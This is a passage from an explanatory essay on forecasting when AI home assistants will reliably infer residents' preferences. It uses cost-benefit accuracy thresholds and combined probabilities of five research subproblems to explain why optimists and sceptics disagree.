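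ARC-AGI-3 is the more relevant of the two. It consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to work out the goal by trying things. AI models' progress on these games between March and September is evidence that they can discover an unstated goal. However, the games give much clearer feedback than a home does. A player who finds the goal completes the level, while an assistant that wrongly concludes that the resident likes being woken at six may get no clear signal of its mistake for weeks, especially if she is too polite to complain.

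Lee argues that the main research problem is deciding whether, when and how a system should act, and that more accurate prediction alone will not solve it. He also describes making models work across different people and devices as a central barrier. A benchmark usually sets in advance when the model must answer and which devices supply the data.

Experts also disagree about how far to trust what models have learned about people from text. This was part of the dispute over GPT-4's grasp of human values, described earlier. Optimists can point to the interviews that helped a recent model predict people's survey answers, while sceptics can point to the digital twins, which did poorly in unfamiliar studies.

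The marketing researchers David Gal and Itamar Simonson gave a reason to expect such disappointments. In Fortune (2021), Gal called claims about how well AI can predict people "grossly exaggerated" and said that predicting choices is quite unlike recognising images or translating. In the underlying academic article, he and Simonson argue that habitual purchases are fairly predictable but that new kinds of decision are not. When someone buys their first tent, the choice may depend on a review or a discount that they come across on the way to the checkout, which data from last month would not include.

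Their article is older than ChatGPT, so its judgement of the technology is out of date. Its argument still applies to better technology, because it concerns information that does not exist yet when the system makes its prediction. How strongly it applies depends on how far ahead the system has to predict. Smart glasses could read the review as the wearer does, and a good language model might correctly guess what the wearer will buy in the next minute. It would still struggle to say in April which tent they will want in June. Optimists who talk about assistants that help in the moment and sceptics who talk about predicting purchases well in advance may both be right.

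The last disagreement is about how reliable a system has to be. Suppose that acting correctly without being asked saves the person *b* minutes, acting wrongly costs *c* minutes, and doing nothing costs nothing. If *p* is the probability that the action is right, acting is worthwhile on average when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which means:

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

With some invented but plausible costs, the required accuracy varies a great deal:

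| Action | Saved if right | Lost if wrong | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning off a lamp | 10 seconds | 20 seconds | 67% |
| Sending a message | 1 minute | 1 hour | 98.4% |
| Transferring money | 2 minutes | 10 hours | 99.7% |

This fits what companies have released. Since 2021, Alexa has been able to switch off lamps based on a guess about what the user wants, while Muse normally asks before it sends messages or spends money. Two people could agree that a model is right 90 per cent of the time but disagree about whether it is ready, because one is thinking of lamps and the other of bank accounts.

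High reliability also takes a long time to demonstrate. To be 95 per cent confident that an assistant meets the standard for transferring money, a tester would need to see about 900 correct transfers in a row. At one transfer a week, that would take the resident 17 years. A company could finish in a day by combining many customers' records, but that would measure the assistant's average reliability, which may differ from its reliability for her.

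### Which problems would better models solve?

Removing the obstacles in earlier sections would require different kinds of progress, and this affects timelines because the models are improving much faster than anything else.

| Subproblem | Would better models help? | What new data would help? | What would someone have to decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a momentary goal | Yes, a lot | Speech, calendars and personal history | Little |
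| Knowing when to speak | Yes | Whole days of recording, including hours when nobody wants help | How many interruptions are acceptable |
| Telling how someone feels | Somewhat | More reliable reports to learn from | Little |
| Separating preferences from habits and lapses | Somewhat, through better assumptions about people | Behaviour in changed circumstances, and the person's own account | What counts as a mistake |
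| Predicting choices in new situations | Yes, but it is unclear how much | The same people in many different situations | Little |
| Noticing preferences that the system itself has changed | Somewhat | Comparison with similar people who do not use it | Which influences are acceptable |
| Judging broad needs | A little | Trials that last months or years | What makes a life go well |
| Settling conflicts between housemates | A little | How much each person would give up | Whose wishes count for how much |

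Forecasts of AI progress mostly concern the second column. If models keep improving at their recent pace, they may well soon name momentary goals about as well as an attentive stranger could. Progress in the third column depends more on how long studies take, since a better model can't shorten a study that has to follow people for a year.

The new assistants may shorten the wait for data, which is probably the best argument for expecting faster progress than in the past. Millions of people could soon be accepting, rejecting and complaining about the assistants' offers, and some will mention that they regret a choice, such as ordering a takeaway. Researchers have never had such records on that scale. However, the records would come from people willing to connect their email and calendars, the assistants' offers would have influenced what those people did, and the companies would have little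 reason to publish the records.

The questions in the last column will not be solved on a particular date, and they do not delay products. A company can sell a system for a shared living room without deciding whose wishes count, in which case the default setting determines whose do. Estimates also differ because an investor who asks when people will buy such systems can ignore these questions, while a philosopher who asks when the systems will serve people well has to consider them.

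### How the chances combine

A forecast also depends on how its author combines the subproblems. Suppose someone thinks that each of these five has a 70 per cent chance of a solution by 2035:

1. naming momentary goals
2. knowing when to speak
3. separating preferences from habits
4. predicting choices in new situations
5. noticing when the system has changed what a person wants

If the five subproblems are independent, the chance of solving them all is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. If solving one would mean solving them all, the chance is 70 per cent. So two people could agree on the odds of solving each subproblem and still differ by a factor of four on the odds of solving all five.

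The truth is probably in between. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of a general advance in AI. With the advance, each subproblem has a 95 per cent chance of being solved, and without it, 45 per cent. The average for each is still 70 per cent, but the chance of solving all five is 0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.45⁵, or about 40 per cent.

| How the five subproblems are related | Chance of solving all five |
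|---|---|
| Independent | 17% |
| Three stand or fall together, the other two are independent | 34% |
| All five depend partly on one general advance | 40% |
| All five stand or fall together | 70% |

A sceptic who lists many obstacles and multiplies the separate probabilities of overcoming them can end up too pessimistic, because the obstacles may not be independent. In the example with the general advance, if researchers have already solved four of the subproblems, the advance has almost certainly happened, and the chance of solving the fifth is about 93 per cent instead of 70.

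Optimists are more likely to go wrong by leaving out a subproblem, which amounts to giving it a 100 per cent chance. Someone who expects the capability soon because models now interpret video and text so well may be considering only the first, second and fourth subproblems. If the five are independent, leaving out habits and the system's own influence raises the estimate from 17 to 34 per cent. A general advance also seems less likely to help with those two than with the others, because somebody has to arrange the comparisons they depend on, such as observing the resident when the biscuits are stale or finding out how she would have lived without the assistant.

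Many products do not need all five. A heating system needs a rough estimate of the temperature someone likes and a way to tell when to leave the thermostat alone, and its owner can correct it by turning a dial. An assistant that arranged the resident's meals, visitors and bedtime would need all five, as well as several of the value decisions.
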